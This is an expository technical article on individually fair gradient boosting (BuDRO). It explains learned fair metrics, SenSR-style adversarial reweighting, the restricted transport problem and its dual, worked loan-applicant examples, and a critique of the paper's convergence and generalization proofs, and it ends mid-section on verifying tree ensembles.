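# Individually Fair Gradient Boosting: the method of Vargo, Zhang, Yurochkin and Sun

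## Individual fairness, fair metrics and the difficulty with trees

Individually fair gradient boosting trains boosted decision trees, a standard kind of model for data in tables, to treat similar people similarly. Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues introduced it as BuDRO in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021). Alexander Vargo and Yuekai Sun were at the University of Michigan, Fan Zhang at ShanghaiTech University, and Mikhail Yurochkin at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Lending and similar decisions often use tabular data, for which boosted trees are popular. But earlier training methods that enforced this sort of fairness did not work for boosted trees, because they needed a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, as a neural network's does.

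BuDRO extends SenSR (Sensitive Subspace Robustness), which Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) presented in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. According to Yurochkin's publication list, SenSR appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, and a paper on learning fairness metrics from data followed the same year. Four papers on individual fairness that Yurochkin and Sun co-wrote appeared at ICLR 2021, including the one on boosted trees.

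### Group and individual fairness

Group fairness compares statistics across groups. For example, a lender might check that its model recognizes creditworthy women at the same rate as creditworthy men. Such checks are appealing largely because they need only group membership and outcomes, but averages can hide unequal treatment of individuals. A lender could even out its rates by rejecting a few strong male applicants and accepting a few weak female ones, and each rejected man could point to a woman with the same finances who got the loan.

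Individual fairness rules that out by comparing people directly. Cynthia Dwork and co-authors gave the usual definition in 2011, and Yurochkin and colleagues start from it. A model h is individually fair if, for every pair of possible inputs x1 and x2,

d_y(h(x1), h(x2)) ≤ L · d_x(x1, x2)

Here d_y measures how far apart two outputs are, d_x measures how far apart two people are for the task, and L is a constant. With L = 2, the scores of two applicants at distance 0.05 can differ by at most 0.1, and two applicants at distance zero must receive the same score.

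Neither individual nor group fairness guarantees the other. If men and women differ in features that are legitimate under the fair metric d_x, a model can treat every similar pair alike and still approve the two groups at different rates. The definition of individual fairness also leaves the hardest question, who is similar to whom, to whoever supplies d_x. For years researchers dismissed individual fairness as impractical because nobody could agree on the answer.

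### Building the fair metric

Vargo and colleagues follow SenSR in learning the fair metric from the data. Deleting the gender column from a table does not remove all information about gender, because other columns still contain some of it. They use a linear model to find that information.

Take gender as the protected attribute. Remove its column and fit a model that predicts gender from everything else, using logistic regression for an attribute with two values and ridge regression for a number such as age. The fitted weights form a vector w, which is the normal to the plane that separates predicted men from predicted women. Moving a person along w changes the predicted gender fastest. The vector w and the gender column's own axis are the sensitive directions, and together they span the sensitive subspace, A. The fair metric projects A out and takes the ordinary Euclidean distance in what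 remains:

d_x(x1, x2) = ‖(I − proj_A)(x1 − x2)‖

Two people who differ only in their gender entry are then at distance zero.

Adult, a benchmark drawn from US census records, illustrates the recipe. It covers about 45,000 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Vargo and colleagues use three sensitive directions: the gender axis, the race axis and the learned gender direction. Their logistic regression predicts gender with nearly 80% accuracy on people it has not seen. Always guessing "male" would score about 67%, so the gain is moderate, but it confirms that the remaining columns carry information about gender. The entries for "husband" and "wife" are among the strongest predictors and get comparatively large weights in w, so a husband and a wife with otherwise identical records are close under the fair metric.

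How close the two people end up depends on how large w's weights are on those two columns. Suppose that w is scaled to length one and has no weight on race, weight a on "wife" and weight −a on "husband". The two people start √2 apart, and after the projection their distance is √(2 − 4a²). This is 0.2 when a = 0.7, but 1 when a = 0.5, which is not very close.

Vargo and colleagues call their metric an approximation, and its treatment of race shows why. The main text mentions classifiers for both gender and race, but the appendix, which gives the details, lists a learned direction for gender only. Under the metric described in the appendix, two people who differ only in the race entry are at distance zero, but differences in other columns that correlate with race still count in full, except for any part that lies along the gender direction.

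A linear classifier also finds only what distinguishes men from women, whereas fairness seems to require knowing what would be different about a particular person had they been of the other gender. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, base the metric on this counterfactual. They assume a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each feature as a function of its causes plus an independent background term. In their example, gender (1 for a man, 0 for a woman) raises education by one unit, and income equals gender plus twice education plus a background term. If a man has education 1 and income 1, switching his gender while holding his background terms fixed gives a woman with education 0 and income −2. She is his counterfactual twin, but the two are 4 units apart if distance is the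 sum of the gaps in education and income.

The projection recipe does badly on this example. With unlimited data and no regularization, logistic regression would learn the direction (−1, 1) in education and income, but the twins differ by (1, 3). Projecting out the learned direction only reduces the Euclidean distance between them from 3.16 to 2.83.

Ehyaei and colleagues instead require that a person and their twins be at distance zero, and that small changes to non-sensitive features produce only small distances. They map the features back to the background terms, measure distance there, and use the resulting metric in the same kind of worst-case training as SenSR. They can replace the worst-case search with a penalty term, which is exact for linear causal models and estimated for non-linear ones. They also bound the error that comes from estimating the causal model from finite data. However,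 someone has to supply or estimate the causal model, and the theory assumes no hidden common causes, which are demanding requirements for data such as a table of loan applicants.

### SenSR and distributionally robust fairness

Even with a good metric, the Lipschitz condition is awkward to use because it covers every possible pair of people. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, call it intractable both to test and to enforce. SenSR replaces it with something closer to an audit, modeled on correspondence studies, in which investigators change one detail of an application and compare the responses. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names.

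SenSR gives the auditor's part to an adversary, an inner maximization that moves training weight to similar people on whom the model does worse. Moving weight from (x1, y1) to (x2, y2), where y is the recorded label, costs d_x²(x1, x2) if the labels match and infinity if they do not. The adversary can therefore change a person's features but never the recorded outcome. Write P_n for the observed data and W(P, P_n) for the cheapest average cost of turning P_n into another distribution P. A model h is (ε, δ)-distributionally robustly fair if

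max over P with W(P, P_n) ≤ ε of E_P[ℓ(h(x), y)] ≤ δ

where ℓ is the loss. In words, the worst average loss that the adversary can cause within its budget ε must stay below δ. The budget is an average over people. With ε = 0.01 the adversary could shift everybody by a fair distance of 0.1, or shift one person in a hundred by a distance of 1 and leave the rest alone. Moves inside the sensitive subspace are free, so changing someone's gender entry uses up none of the budget.

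Training against this adversary (an instance of distributionally robust optimization, or DRO) alternates between two steps. For each training person (x_i, y_i), SenSR searches for the input x that maximizes

ℓ(h(x), y_i) − λ · d_x²(x, x_i)

where λ is a price on distance, which the algorithm raises when the average move overshoots the budget and lowers when there is budget to spare. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss at the inputs it has found. The search runs over the whole input space, so it can expose unfair treatment of kinds of people who never appear in the training data.

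This definition of fairness differs slightly from that of Dwork and co-authors. The budget is an average, so the audit detects violations only in aggregate, but averaging lets Yurochkin and colleagues optimize the problem efficiently and gives them a guarantee that carries over from the sample to the population. Their definition also compares the model's output on a similar person with the training label, whereas the original compares the model's outputs on two similar people. They count this as a benefit, since a model that passes is accurate on the training data as well as fair.

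A year later, two of the three authors, Yurochkin and Sun, objected to the same feature in the SenSeI paper because it ties fairness to accuracy, and the two goals usually conflict. For example, a model that gives everyone a probability of one half treats people identically, and the adversary gains nothing by moving anyone. But its logistic loss is about 0.69 for every person, so it fails SenSR's test for any δ below that. SenSeI measures how far apart the model's outputs on similar people are, without looking at labels, so a constant model passes perfectly. Accuracy comes in through a separate term whose relative weight the user can set. The objection seems right as a point about definitions. It matters less for training, because any usable method has to reward accuracy somewhere, and SenSR mostly lacks a separate way to set the trade-off. BuDRO, published at the same conference as SenSeI,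 kept SenSR's definition, and SenSeI is also a method for smooth models.

Biased labels in lending or hiring records cause another difficulty, because a rule that compares people only under the same recorded label takes the labels as given. Suppose that past loan officers marked a woman as a bad risk and a man at fair distance zero from her as a good one. A model that copies both records does very badly in the worst case, because the adversary can exchange the two people's features without moving any fair distance, while leaving their labels in place. Training therefore pushes both scores toward a probability of one half, even if the woman was a good risk all along. If the old bias affected everyone in a neighborhood equally, similar people carry the same wrong label, and exchanging their features does not reveal the bias.

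### Why SenSR fails on trees

A decision tree sends each person through a series of threshold tests, such as whether a credit score is above 650, and gives everyone who ends up in the same leaf the same number. One small tree predicts poorly, so gradient boosting adds up many of them. The method goes back to a 2001 paper by Jerome Friedman (Jiang, Cao et al., *OmniTabBench*, 2026). In each round, it computes a correction for every person in the training data from how the loss would change if that person's prediction moved slightly. For a person with label 1 and a predicted probability of 0.3, the correction under logistic loss is 0.7. The method then fits a new small tree to the corrections and adds a fraction of that tree to the running total. This amounts to gradient descent on the predictions, and it never needs to differentiate a tree. Popular implementations include XGBoost (used by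 BuDRO), LightGBM and CatBoost.

Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained across many datasets, have since passed boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Prior Labs, which makes one such model, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that only foundation models and automated model-building systems are in the top ten of the TabArena leaderboard. The ranking is less settled on harder data. *Beyond IID* (2026), which compared 11 models on 142 datasets and had some authors from Prior Labs, found trees and conventional neural networks ahead on very large tables and on groups absent from the training data, where Prior Labs still reported tuned neural networks ahead in September.

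SenSR needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, which is not the derivative that boosting uses. Its adversary follows this gradient to find the small change to a person's features that would increase the loss most. Take a tree that outputs 0.2 for credit scores below 650 and 0.8 for those above. At 640 the gradient is zero, as it is everywhere except at 650, where it does not exist. The gradient of the distance penalty is also zero at the starting point, so the search stays at 640 and misses that raising the credit score by just over ten points would quadruple the output. SenSR's other step also fails, because it updates the model's parameters along a gradient, and a tree's choice of which feature to split on cannot be changed by small amounts.

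Boosting already offers a substitute for the second step, because it improves a model without differentiating it. The adversary's search needed a new approach, so Vargo and colleagues let the adversary move weight only among the training points, where the loss can be evaluated without a gradient.

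## How the method trains fair trees with an adversary limited to the training data

The adversary can use only training points, so it searches a finite list. In each round, BuDRO computes the model's losses at the training inputs, finds the way of moving the weight that increases the loss most, and uses XGBoost to fit one more tree to the reweighted data.

### The restricted robust loss

Each of the n training people (x_i, y_i) starts with weight 1/n. The adversary may place weight on any training input with either label, which gives it 2n points to choose from. As in SenSR, moving weight costs the squared fair distance, and the weight keeps the label it started with. The restricted robust loss is the worst average loss that the adversary can reach within its budget:

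L(f) = max over P on the 2n points with W(P, P_n) ≤ ε of E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Vargo and colleagues write this as a linear program with two n × n matrices. The first, C, holds the squared fair distances, C_ij = d_x²(x_i, x_j), and never changes. The second, R, holds the losses R_ij = ℓ(f(x_i), y_j), meaning the loss on person i's features combined with person j's label. It changes every round. The unknown is the transport plan Π, whose entry Π_ij is the weight that moves from person j to person i. The adversary's problem is then to

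maximize ⟨R, Π⟩ = Σ_ij R_ij Π_ij

subject to Π_ij ≥ 0, Σ_i Π_ij = 1/n for every j, and ⟨C, Π⟩ ≤ ε

The column-sum constraints require each person's weight to be assigned somewhere, possibly to that same person. Nothing limits how much weight one person can receive. The model enters the problem only through the entries of R, so it does not need to be continuous.

### Four loan applicants

Suppose a lender has records of four people. A and B had a credit score of 1 and repaid (label 1), while C and D had a score of 0 and defaulted (label 0). A and C are men, and B and D are women. The fair distance between two people is the difference in their scores, so gender does not count. But the model uses gender, and it predicts repayment probabilities of 0.9 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. The log loss for each person is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the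 recorded label. The losses for A, B, C and D are 0.105, 0.916, 0.223 and 0.105, with a mean of 0.338.

With a budget close to zero, the adversary can still move weight between A and B and between C and D without using any of it. The model does worse on B than on A, so the adversary moves A's weight to B, and it moves D's weight to C for the same reason. The average loss rises to (2 × 0.916 + 2 × 0.223)/4 = 0.570.

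A budget of 0.05 also allows some moves between the two scores, each using 1 unit of budget per unit of weight. Moving a defaulter's weight from C to A raises its loss from 0.223 to 2.303, a gain of 2.079 per unit, because the model gives A only a 0.1 chance of defaulting. Moving a repayer's weight from B to D gains only 1.386 per unit. The adversary therefore uses the whole budget to move defaulters' weight from C to A. This puts weight 0.05 on A with label 0 and brings the loss to 0.570 + 0.05 × 2.079 = 0.674.

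The adversary can make this move only because it may pair a training input with either label. If it had to use the recorded pairs, it could place the repayers' weight only on A and B and the defaulters' weight only on C and D, and the loss would stay at 0.570 for any budget.

The move between A and C, which uses some of the budget, also tests something different from the moves that use none. A and C have different credit scores, which is a legitimate reason to treat them differently, yet the adversary can still increase the loss by exploiting the model's confidence about A. With a budget of 1, it could put all the repayers' weight on D and all the defaulters' weight on A. The model's best response would then be to give everyone a probability of one half. So ε controls both how strictly the model must ignore gender and how far it may rely on the credit score.

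### From the plan to the next tree

Boosting needs to know how L(f) would change if the prediction for each person moved slightly. This looks awkward, since L is itself a maximum and the best plan changes with the predictions. Danskin's theorem removes the difficulty. If a single distribution P* attains the maximum, the derivative of the maximum is the derivative of the average loss with P* held fixed:

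∂L/∂f(x_i) = Σ_y P*(x_i, y) · ∂ℓ(f(x_i), y)/∂f(x_i), summed over y = 0 and y = 1

The right side differentiates the loss only with respect to the model's output, so it works for trees. P*(x_i, 1) is the sum of the entries in row i of the plan that come from people with label 1, and P*(x_i, 0) is the corresponding sum for label 0.

Boosted classifiers usually add up log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the derivative of the log loss with respect to the log-odds is p − y. In ordinary training, B has weight 0.25 and a gradient of 0.25 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.15. With the adversary, B has weight 0.5 and a gradient of −0.30, which doubles the push to raise B's score. The gradients for all four people are as follows.

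| Applicant | Probability | Ordinary training | ε near 0 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (man, repaid) | 0.9 | −0.025 | 0 | +0.045 |
| B (woman, repaid) | 0.4 | −0.150 | −0.300 | −0.300 |
| C (man, defaulted) | 0.2 | +0.050 | +0.100 | +0.090 |
| D (woman, defaulted) | 0.1 | +0.025 | 0 | 0 |

Boosting moves each prediction against its gradient. Ordinary training would raise A's score further, but at ε = 0.05 the sign of A's gradient flips, so boosting lowers A's score while still raising B's.

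The condition that there is a single worst case matters for trees, which often produce ties because they give everyone in a leaf the same output. If the model gave A and B the same probability, the adversary could put the weight on either. L would then have a kink, and the formula would return one of several possible slopes.

BuDRO uses XGBoost to calculate the gradient. It builds a table of 2n rows, one for each pairing of a training input with a label, and gives each row the weight P*(x_i, y). XGBoost then takes one ordinary boosting step on the weighted table. With four applicants and a budget of 0.05, only three of the eight rows have nonzero weight: B with label 1 (0.50), C with label 0 (0.45) and A with label 0 (0.05). Any boosting library that accepts row weights could replace XGBoost.

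Implementers will find two oddities in the paper's pseudocode. It fills C with plain distances, although the derivation squares them. It also fits the first tree to the unweighted table, in which every input appears once with each label, so the inputs don't help predict the label and the model starts out constant. A constant start is normal in boosting and does no harm.

### Replacing the plan with a price

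The linear program has n² unknowns, and BuDRO has to solve a new one before every tree. Adult's training split has 36,177 people, so the plan has about 1.3 billion entries. Vargo and colleagues avoid solving for the plan directly by using the dual problem, which has a single unknown.

Instead of limiting the adversary's spending, charge it a price η ≥ 0 per unit of cost and credit it with ηε. Any plan within the budget satisfies

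⟨R, Π⟩ ≤ ⟨R, Π⟩ + η(ε − ⟨C, Π⟩) = εη + Σ_ij (R_ij − ηC_ij) Π_ij

because the added term is not negative. Now drop the budget and make the right side as large as possible. The columns no longer affect one another, so each person's weight goes entirely to the destination i with the largest R_ij − ηC_ij. This gives an upper bound on L(f) for every price, and by linear programming duality the lowest of these bounds is L(f) itself:

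L(f) = min over η ≥ 0 of εη + (1/n) Σ_j max_i (R_ij − ηC_ij)

SenSR has the same dual, except that its inner maximum runs over every possible input rather than n known ones.

For the four applicants at ε = 0.05, the expression to minimize is

0.05η + ½ max(0.916, 2.303 − η) + ½ max(0.223, 2.303 − η)

The objective falls with slope −0.95 until η = 1.386, then with slope −0.45 until η = 2.079, and rises with slope 0.05 from there. The minimum is therefore at η ≈ 2.08, where the value is 0.104 + 0.458 + 0.112 = 0.674, as before. This η equals the gain per unit of cost from moving a defaulter's weight to A, the move that used up the budget.

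The slope at any η is ε minus the average transport cost of the moves the adversary would choose at that η. At η = 1.5, both defaulters' weight would move to A, for an average transport cost of 0.5, so η is too low. At η = 2.5, no weight would move between scores, so η is too high. The stochastic solver estimates this average from a random batch of people and adjusts η accordingly. On Adult, Vargo and colleagues used batches of 200 people and adjusted η 100 times per round. German credit has only 800 people in its training set, so they computed the slope in full and found η by bisection, which takes about 30 evaluations.

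Vargo and colleagues say that finding the dual variable η takes O(n) time. Recovering the transport plan from η takes O(n²), because the algorithm has to compare n destinations for each of n people. But most destinations are too far away to matter. Moving person j's weight to person i beats leaving it in place only if the increase in loss, R_ij − R_jj, exceeds ηC_ij. With the four applicants' losses and η = 2.08, this rules out any destination at a squared distance above about 1.06. Vargo and colleagues suggest listing each person's neighbors once, before training, and searching only those. If nobody has more than m neighbors, the time drops to O(nm), and they expect the method to be feasible wherever ordinary boosting is. That seems optimistic for data in which thousands of people share the same few attributes, because m is then a large part of n. Distant moves also become worthwhile when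 η is small.

### Rounding the plan

The value of η does not completely determine the plan. At η ≈ 2.08, A and C are equally good destinations for a defaulter's weight, and the true optimum moves 0.05 of it to A and leaves the rest on C. BuDRO instead moves each person's whole weight of 1/n to one destination, picked at random from the equally good ones.

In the example, a single such move to A uses 0.25, five times the budget. Two people face the tie, so the random choice moves neither with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2, and both with probability 1/4. The loss is then 0.570, 1.090 or 1.609 respectively, while the correct value is 0.674. A small numerical error in the dual variable removes the randomness but doesn't solve the problem. If the variable is slightly too high, neither person moves to A, and if it is slightly too low, both do, which uses ten times the budget.

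Rounding usually matters less than it does in the four-person example, because each person has a much smaller share of the weight in real data. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) showed in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that problems of this type have a worst case that splits the weight of at most one data point, provided a worst case exists. A counting argument gives the same result for BuDRO's linear program. The program has n + 1 constraints, so some optimal plan has at most n + 1 nonzero entries. Each of the n columns needs at least one of them, so at most one person is split. Moving that person whole would exceed the budget by at most the largest squared distance divided by n.

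The larger danger is that many people reach a tie at the same value of the dual variable. Two people with the same label at fair distance zero, like C and D, have identical columns in both matrices, so they always tie together. Such pairs are common because a fair metric deliberately ignores some directions. Vargo and colleagues report that many pairs in their data are at distance zero and often get the same prediction too, so they gave up on recovering the exact plan. They say it is "not exactly clear" how good the rounded plan is, and rely on experiments to show that it works.

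A more careful rounding may be possible. Choosing one destination per person within a total budget is the multiple-choice knapsack problem. *Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (Pawlewicz, 2026) describes a greedy rule for it that takes linear time in the number of options. In BuDRO, the rule would start everyone at the highest-loss destination that uses none of the budget, rank the possible moves to higher-loss destinations by added loss per unit of budget, and take them in that order until the next one no longer fits. The result never exceeds the budget, has the highest loss possible for the amount it uses, and leaves less unused than one maximal move would require. With four applicants, the rule would make no moves that use the budget and would stop at 0.570, but with thousands the unused part would be tiny. The paper does not discuss fairness, and the rule remains untested in BuDRO.

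The rounding affects the weights on which the trees train, so the budget the adversary uses may differ from the one the user sets. It does not affect the measurement of L(f) for a finished model, because the dual gives that value without a transport plan. A poorly estimated dual variable can only make the value too high.

### The entropy-regularized variant

Vargo and colleagues also offer a version that spreads weight over the good destinations instead of picking one. It subtracts γ Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij from the objective, which rewards plans that are spread out, and the solution has a closed form:

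Π_ij = (1/n) · exp((R_ij − ηC_ij)/γ) / Σ_k exp((R_kj − ηC_kj)/γ)

The plan divides each person's weight among all destinations, with most of it on the best ones and equal shares for exact ties. The algorithm then only has to find the multiplier at which the plan's transport cost equals ε, which usually takes 10 to 20 evaluations. For the four applicants with γ = 0.1, that multiplier is about 2.27. The plan puts weight 0.05 on A with label 0, as the exact solution does, but it leaves about 0.11 on D that the exact plan moves to C. The loss is 0.661, slightly below the exact value of 0.674. A smaller γ would bring the loss closer to that value.

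They used this version for COMPAS, a data set of 5,278 criminal defendants. In the main text they attribute the choice to the small size of the data set, but in the appendix they attribute it to ties. After preprocessing, only one of the seven features is continuous, so many pairs are at the same distance. The appendix's explanation is more convincing, since the German credit data set is even smaller and did not need this version. When large groups of people have identical columns, random whole moves can miss the budget by a wide margin, while the smoothed plan meets it.

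The basic version keeps at least two n × n matrices in memory, and each takes more than 10 gigabytes for about 40,000 people. A stochastic version avoids this by working on a few columns at a time.

### Power lost by searching only observed people

If B were missing from the lender's records, the model could still give 0.4 to any woman with a score of 1. But the adversary would have no such woman to move A's weight to, and with a budget near zero the unequal treatment would not affect L(f). SenSR's adversary could have tried A's record with the gender switched. Vargo and colleagues concede that this loss of power is the main drawback of their approach, and that allowing both labels only partly makes up for it. The error shrinks as the data grow, though slowly when people differ in many ways. It is likely to be worst for groups with few members in the training data, who are often the people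 a fairness method should protect.

Vargo and colleagues note that limiting the adversary to the training data does not protect against adversarial attacks, in which someone constructs a new input to fool the model. Fairness training can work with existing people as long as the data are diverse enough. Their synthetic example has 150 loan applicants, 125 from mostly white neighborhoods and 25 from mostly nonwhite ones, and repayment patterns differ between the two groups. Under ordinary boosting, applicants from neighborhoods with medium to high nonwhite shares needed clearly higher credit scores. With BuDRO, the threshold was about the same everywhere, so 25 people were enough in this problem, which had only two features.

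The destinations in the linear program need not be real people, however. One could add a copy of each applicant with the gender entry switched, at fair distance zero from the original, and evaluate the model on the copies too. Vargo and colleagues create such copies, but only to test the finished models.

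## The convergence and generalization theorems, and whether they cover trees

Vargo and colleagues prove that boosting reaches the lowest possible restricted robust loss L(f) in their convergence theorems. In their generalization theorem, they prove that the finished model's L(f), which uses only training points, is close to the worst-case loss over the whole population. Both kinds of theorem assume smoothness that is missing with trees. The convergence proof needs L(f) to be smooth, but L(f) can have kinks with any kind of model. The generalization theorem needs the loss to change gradually with the input, but with trees it jumps.

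### Convergence

The convergence theorems treat a model as a list of n scores, one per training person. They need three assumptions:

- The loss is convex and twice differentiable in the score, and its slope changes at a rate of at most ω₁. For log loss, ω₁ = 1/4 is enough.
- In every round, the weak learner (here a small tree) finds a direction h_t that points sufficiently downhill, meaning −⟨∇L(f_t), h_t⟩ ≥ c‖∇L(f_t)‖‖h_t‖ for some fixed c > 0.
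- The step size is α_t = −⟨∇L(f_t), h_t⟩ / (ω₁‖h_t‖²).

Theorem A.3 then concludes that the gradient ∇L(f_t) shrinks to zero. By Theorem A.4, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

The proof is the usual one for gradient descent. If the gradient of L also changes at a rate of at most ω₁, each step lowers L by at least c²‖∇L(f_t)‖²/(2ω₁). L cannot fall below zero, so these reductions have a finite sum, and the gradients must shrink to zero. Theorem A.4 follows because the gradient of a convex function is zero only at a minimum.

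Lemma A.5 states that L is as smooth as the loss, but its proof has an error. The proof differentiates L as a weighted sum of losses with the weights held fixed, when in fact the weights are the adversary's worst case and change with the scores. L is still convex, because it is the maximum of convex functions, one for each transport plan, but its gradient can jump where two plans tie for the maximum.

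This breaks Theorem A.3 itself, as an example with two people shows. A man who repaid and a woman who defaulted are at fair distance zero, and the model gives them log-odds a and b. The adversary puts the "repaid" label on whoever has the lower score and the "defaulted" label on the other, so

L = ½ ln(1 + e^(−min(a,b))) + ½ ln(1 + e^(max(a,b)))

The minimum is 0.693, at a = b = 0. If the scores start at a = −0.1 and b = 0.1 and the learner follows the gradient exactly, the prescribed step moves them to 0.95 and −0.95, which raises L from 0.744 to 1.28. The two scores then keep swapping and settle into alternating between about 0.66 and −0.66, where L stays at 1.08, and the gradient never shrinks. Theorem A.4 is still true, but there is nothing here for it to apply to, because L has a kink at its minimum.

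Small steps limit the damage. BuDRO used a learning rate of 0.005 on Adult and German credit, and at that rate XGBoost's usual update, without regularization, would keep the two scores within about 0.005 of zero. In the standard theory for convex functions with kinks, steps that shrink slowly enough reach the minimum, but the learner must follow a subgradient (one of the possible slopes at a kink), which a small tree only approximates.

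The entropy-regularized variant would repair the proof. Its optimal plan is always unique, so the smoothed loss has no kinks, and for log loss its slope changes at a rate of at most 1/4 + 1/γ. Theorem A.3 holds for the smoothed loss with that constant in place of ω₁. Training is slower, however, because the steps must be 41 times shorter at γ = 0.1. Minimizing the smoothed loss can also leave L as much as γ ln n above its minimum. COMPAS has 4,222 people in its training set, so ln n is about 8.3, and a useful guarantee needs γ near 0.001 and steps about 4,000 times shorter.

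Even a repaired theorem would not describe the algorithm that Vargo and colleagues ran, so the evidence that training works has to come from the experiments. BuDRO follows a rounded plan, uses XGBoost's own step rule and stops after 68 to 180 trees, and on Adult it estimates the dual variable from random batches. The trees for COMPAS have depth 2, so each one sorts people into at most four groups, and nothing guarantees that four groups will track the gradient well enough.

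### From the training points to the population

Theorem 3.4 compares L(f) with L_r(f), the worst-case loss when the adversary starts from the true population and can move weight anywhere in the input space. It also makes three assumptions:

- The input space has a finite diameter D under the fair metric.
- The loss is bounded, and for every model under consideration it differs by at most ω₂ · d_x(x1, x2) between two inputs with the same label. This is a Lipschitz condition.
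- For every input x and every radius r < 1, at least a share δr^d of the population lies within fair distance r of x.

With high probability, and up to constants, the largest difference between L(f) and L_r(f) over all these models is then at most

n^(−1/(2d)) · (ω₂ + 2ω₂D/√ε) + 1/√n

The second term covers the step from the sample to the population. The first is the cost of searching only training points, and it comes from a covering argument. Let the unrestricted adversary choose the best destination for each person's weight, and draw a ball of radius n^(−1/(2d)) around it. By the third assumption, the ball holds at least a share δ/√n of the population. The chance that all n training points miss it is at most (1 − δ/√n)^n, which is tiny for large n. So the restricted adversary almost always has a training point close to where it would like to go. Using that point changes the loss by at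 most ω₂ times the radius, and the transport cost changes little too. (The destinations depend on the data, which the proof overlooks, but covering the space with fixed balls corrects this without changing the rate.)

The rate is slow when d is large. For Adult's 36,177 training points, the factor n^(−1/(2d)) is 0.07 at d = 2, 0.35 at d = 5 and 0.87 at d = 38. Even at d = 2, the factor is too large for the theorem to improve on a simpler bound. Under the Lipschitz assumption, an adversary with budget ε can raise the average loss by at most ω₂√ε, which is 0.63ω₂ at the budget of 0.4 used for Adult, so the restricted and unrestricted searches on the same sample cannot differ by more than that. If D is 3, which is low for data with five standardized columns, the theorem's first term alone is 0.76ω₂ at d = 2.

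Vargo and colleagues remark that d may be smaller than the number of features because few directions are sensitive, which makes the adversary's search effectively low-dimensional. That doesn't follow from the third assumption as written. A ball under the fair metric extends freely along the sensitive directions, which the metric ignores, and is narrow in all the others, so d is the number of directions that are not sensitive. The Adult dataset has 41 columns and three sensitive directions, so d is 38.

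A better argument for a small d is that only five of Adult's columns are continuous, and the rest record categories. If the input space contains only possible records, d can be about 5, but δ can then be no larger than roughly the share of the rarest combination of categories. With 36,177 people, the proof's bound on the chance that some ball is empty exceeds 1 when δ is below about 0.055. At most 18 combinations can each hold that share of the population, and Adult has far more than 18.

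### The Lipschitz assumption

A tree's output jumps at every threshold, so two people on either side of a threshold can have very different losses while being almost no distance apart. If the feature is continuous, no finite ω₂ works. Whole-number features are less of a problem because different values are at least one unit apart, so a large enough ω₂ may work.

The directions that the metric ignores are a worse problem. In the four-applicant example, A and B are at fair distance zero, but with the label "repaid" the loss is 0.105 on A's features and 0.916 on B's. The assumption would require 0.811 ≤ ω₂ · 0, which no ω₂ satisfies. BuDRO's models violate the assumption in the same way. Vargo and colleagues left the gender and race columns in Adult, and the trained model's decision still depended on those two entries for about 4% of test people, although changing them produces a fair distance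 of zero.

Yurochkin and colleagues make the same assumption for SenSR. They stress that the constant is not the one in the definition of individual fairness and "may be much larger", so most models that satisfy the assumption are not fair in a meaningful sense. This answers the worry that the theorem assumes fairness to prove it, but only for pairs of people at a positive distance from each other. At distance zero, any finite constant requires equal losses. If the metric shrank the sensitive directions instead of deleting them, a smooth neural network would have a finite constant, but a tree still would not, because its output jumps at each split.

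The assumption also hides a gap in the coverage condition. Balls under the fair metric ignore gender, so data on men alone can satisfy the condition, even when women like applicant B are missing. The theorem rules out undetected unfairness to such women only because it assumes that the model never treats them differently from similar men.

The 1/√n term is also a problem for trees. It comes from SenSR's analysis, which measures the complexity of a class of models by how many of its models are needed to approximate all the others at every input. That number is infinite for trees with continuous thresholds, because the predictions of a tree that splits at 650 and one that splits at 650.1 differ by the full jump for anyone whose value falls between the two.

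A condition better suited to trees would use the boxes into which the trees together divide the input space, because the prediction is constant within each box. Suppose each person's best destination is in the same box as a training point within fair distance r of it. Sending the weight to that point instead leaves the loss unchanged and changes only the transport cost. If the loss never exceeds M, the dual variable is at most M/ε, and the restricted and unrestricted searches on the sample differ by at most 2MDr/ε, a bound that doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

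This condition is plausible for COMPAS, where six of the seven columns hold only zeros and ones and the trees are shallow. It is implausible for Adult, where the model has 180 trees of depth 14, each with up to 16,384 leaves, so the boxes could far outnumber the people.

### The performance gap as a certificate

Vargo and colleagues propose certifying a finished model by its performance gap, which is L(f) minus the ordinary average loss. A small gap means the adversary gains little by moving weight to similar people. For the four applicants, the gap is 0.570 − 0.338 = 0.232 with a budget near zero and 0.336 with a budget of 0.05.

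A model that ignores gender can still have a nonzero gap. Suppose it gives 0.9 to everyone with a credit score of 1 and 0.1 to everyone else. Its gap is zero with a budget near zero, but 0.11 with a budget of 0.05, because the adversary can then exploit the model's legitimate use of the credit score. So no single gap value separates fair models from unfair ones, and the gap is most useful for comparing models at the same budget.

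The certificate's main weakness is that the restricted search can only underestimate the gap an unrestricted search would find in the same data. A small gap therefore does not show that the model is fair, although a large one does show that it is unfair under the chosen metric. Theorem 3.4 was meant to justify inferring fairness from a small gap, but it does not cover trees. The gap is also an average, so if one of the 36,177 people in the Adult dataset has a similar counterpart whose loss is 2.3 higher, that adds only 0.00006. An error in the fair metric affects the certificate as much as it affects training.

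Computing the gap on held-out people would at least remove the advantage of having trained against the same points, and it would take little compute because it needs one more solution of the dual. Vargo and colleagues list certification among their contributions but report the gap for none of their trained models. They report consistency instead, to avoid favoring methods that use the fair metric in training. This is a good reason to report consistency, but it doesn't justify omitting the gap.

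### Verifying trees over the whole input space

A tree ensemble has finitely many boxes, so a solver can in principle search all of them, including those without a training point. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) call an ensemble sensitive to a feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature get different classes. A stricter version of the definition also requires the model to be confident about both.

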